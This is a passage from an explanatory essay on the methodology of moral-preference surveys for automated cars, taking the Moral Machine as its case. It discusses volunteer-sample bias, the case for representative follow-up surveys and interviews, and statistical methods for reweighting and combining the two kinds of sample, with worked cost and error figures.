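One objection to publishing results from volunteers first is that people remember them as the answer. Willems (2018), in *Global Survey Reveals Who We'd Prefer to Sacrifice*, told readers of a car news site that "now we know exactly" whom the public would prefer to sacrifice. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reported that the researchers took the link between countries' incomes and their answers as evidence that the mostly young, male respondents were generally representative. In the paper, Awad and colleagues were more cautious. They called such links good signals about reliability but said the sample wasn't guaranteed to be representative.

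Researchers can contribute to the problem themselves. In the same paper, Awad and colleagues tell policymakers that there would be "strong public agreement" with programming cars to save the many, but a forced choice among volunteers can't establish how many people support a rule.

Later researchers also reuse first results. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* reports Awad as saying that the original purpose was purely descriptive, but he also helped design the voting system that would have let cars act on the data. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compared AI agents' choices with the Moral Machine's aggregate judgements seven years after those judgements were published. This is a reasonable way to see how agents with different training differ, but an agent that disagreed with those judgements could still agree with the public.

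Researchers could reduce the risk by publishing an interval that allows for selection bias as well as random error. For example, if the volunteers' preference for the young might be off by 0.15 in either direction, the Moral Machine's figure of 0.49 would become a range from 0.34 to 0.64. A journalist would find it harder to present a range as exactly what the public wants. Researchers could also delay publicity until the representative survey is complete, although a website that needs visitors can't avoid publicity altogether.

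Another objection is that the follow-up may never happen. Other teams have tested parts of the Moral Machine, but none of the studies described above tested all nine factors in representative samples in several countries. The incentives are weak, because a follow-up costs more than the website and may only confirm what people think they already know. In the invented programme, a manager who had seen the website's results might ask why the company should spend another $400,000.

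This is a strong reason to commit the money in advance, but the follow-up doesn't have to be so large. Interviewing 1,000 people in each of two countries would cost $80,000 and measure the average effects of the six factors with a typical error of about 0.9 points in each country. A company that can guarantee a survey of this size is in a better position than one that hopes to pay for five countries later. A company that can't guarantee even that should spend the website's budget on the survey.

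### Starting with interviews or a small survey

Someone has to write the list of 60 factors, and volunteers clicking on pictures can't add to it. Interviews are better for finding missing factors, as the interviews about kidney patients showed. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgement in traffic simulations, reports that some researchers recommend a "hybrid" approach that combines ordinary people's moral intuitions with expert judgement. For an automated car, engineers might point out that its sensors can't reliably recognise a pedestrian's age, and wheelchair users might mention how long cars wait for them at a crossing.

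A website's design can also exclude an entire kind of concern. Takaguchi and colleagues found that people in both the United Kingdom and Japan were less willing to buy a driverless car with a mandatory ethical setting than one that let them choose. The Moral Machine could not have revealed this preference, however many people visited, because it varied only the details of the accident. Forty interviews at an assumed $250 each would cost $10,000, so a company could hold them before any of the other studies.

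A small representative survey is also often a better screen than a website. At the prices in the example, interviewing 2,000 people in one country would cost $80,000 and give a typical error of 2.0 points for the average effect of each of the 60 factors. That matches the website's accuracy at about half the cost. About 400 of them would have difficulty walking, so the company would probably not dismiss the factor that the website missed. It would learn little about combinations of factors, but it could study those later among the few factors that mattered.

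This is a serious objection to starting with volunteers, and it is usually decisive for a company that sells in one country. It is weaker for researchers who want to map 100 countries, because 2,000 interviews in each would cost $8 million at the same price, and many countries have no suitable panel. It is also weaker when the website already exists for another purpose, as a chatbot company's app does.

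### Correcting a large sample with a small one

A company can use both kinds of sample, because a small probability sample can show how volunteers differ from the public on traits that official statistics don't record. In the earlier example, people interested in driverless technology made up 80% of a website's visitors but 20% of the public, so the website's estimate of the preference for the young was 0.46 instead of 0.34. Researchers could measure the 20% share by surveying 1,000 randomly chosen people, then reweight the volunteers to correct the estimate to 0.34.

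A survey of 1,000 people needs only one question to estimate the share who are interested. That estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which adds only about 0.0025 to the error of the corrected effect. If the same people each judged two dilemmas about age, the effect estimated from their answers would have a standard error of about 0.02. But the correction assumes that interested people who visit the website answer like interested people who don't, so researchers should include a few of the website's dilemmas in the survey to check this.

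When both samples answer the same dilemmas, researchers can also average the two estimates. The best weight for the volunteers' estimate is approximately *v* / (*v* + *b*²), where *v* is the variance of the survey's estimate and *b* is the volunteers' typical systematic error. Suppose the survey gives an effect of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.03, the volunteers give 0.45, and *b* is 0.04. The volunteers' estimate gets a weight of 0.0009 / 0.0025 = 0.36, and the combined estimate is 0.418. Its typical error is 0.024 instead of 0.03, the same improvement as interviewing 56% more people for the survey.

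Researchers can estimate *b* if the two samples share several factors. They square the difference between the samples for each factor, average the squares, and subtract *v*. If the average is 0.0025 and *v* is 0.0009, *b*² is 0.0016 and *b* is 0.04. An estimate based on six factors is rough, and if all the volunteers' effects are too large, researchers should first subtract the average difference. They couldn't easily compare the Swedish survey with the Moral Machine this way, because the two used different dilemmas.

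The carmaker can also use the surveys to check the factors it dropped based on the website's results. If each of the 10,000 people in the five countries judged two extra dilemmas, each with six of the 54 dropped factors, every dropped factor would appear in about 2,200 decisions. The standard error of each average effect across the countries would be about 0.021, so an effect of 0.08, like that of slow walking in the earlier example, would have about a 96% chance of being statistically significant. With 54 factors to check, two or three would probably reach significance by chance, so the carmaker should retest any significant factors before adding them to the design.
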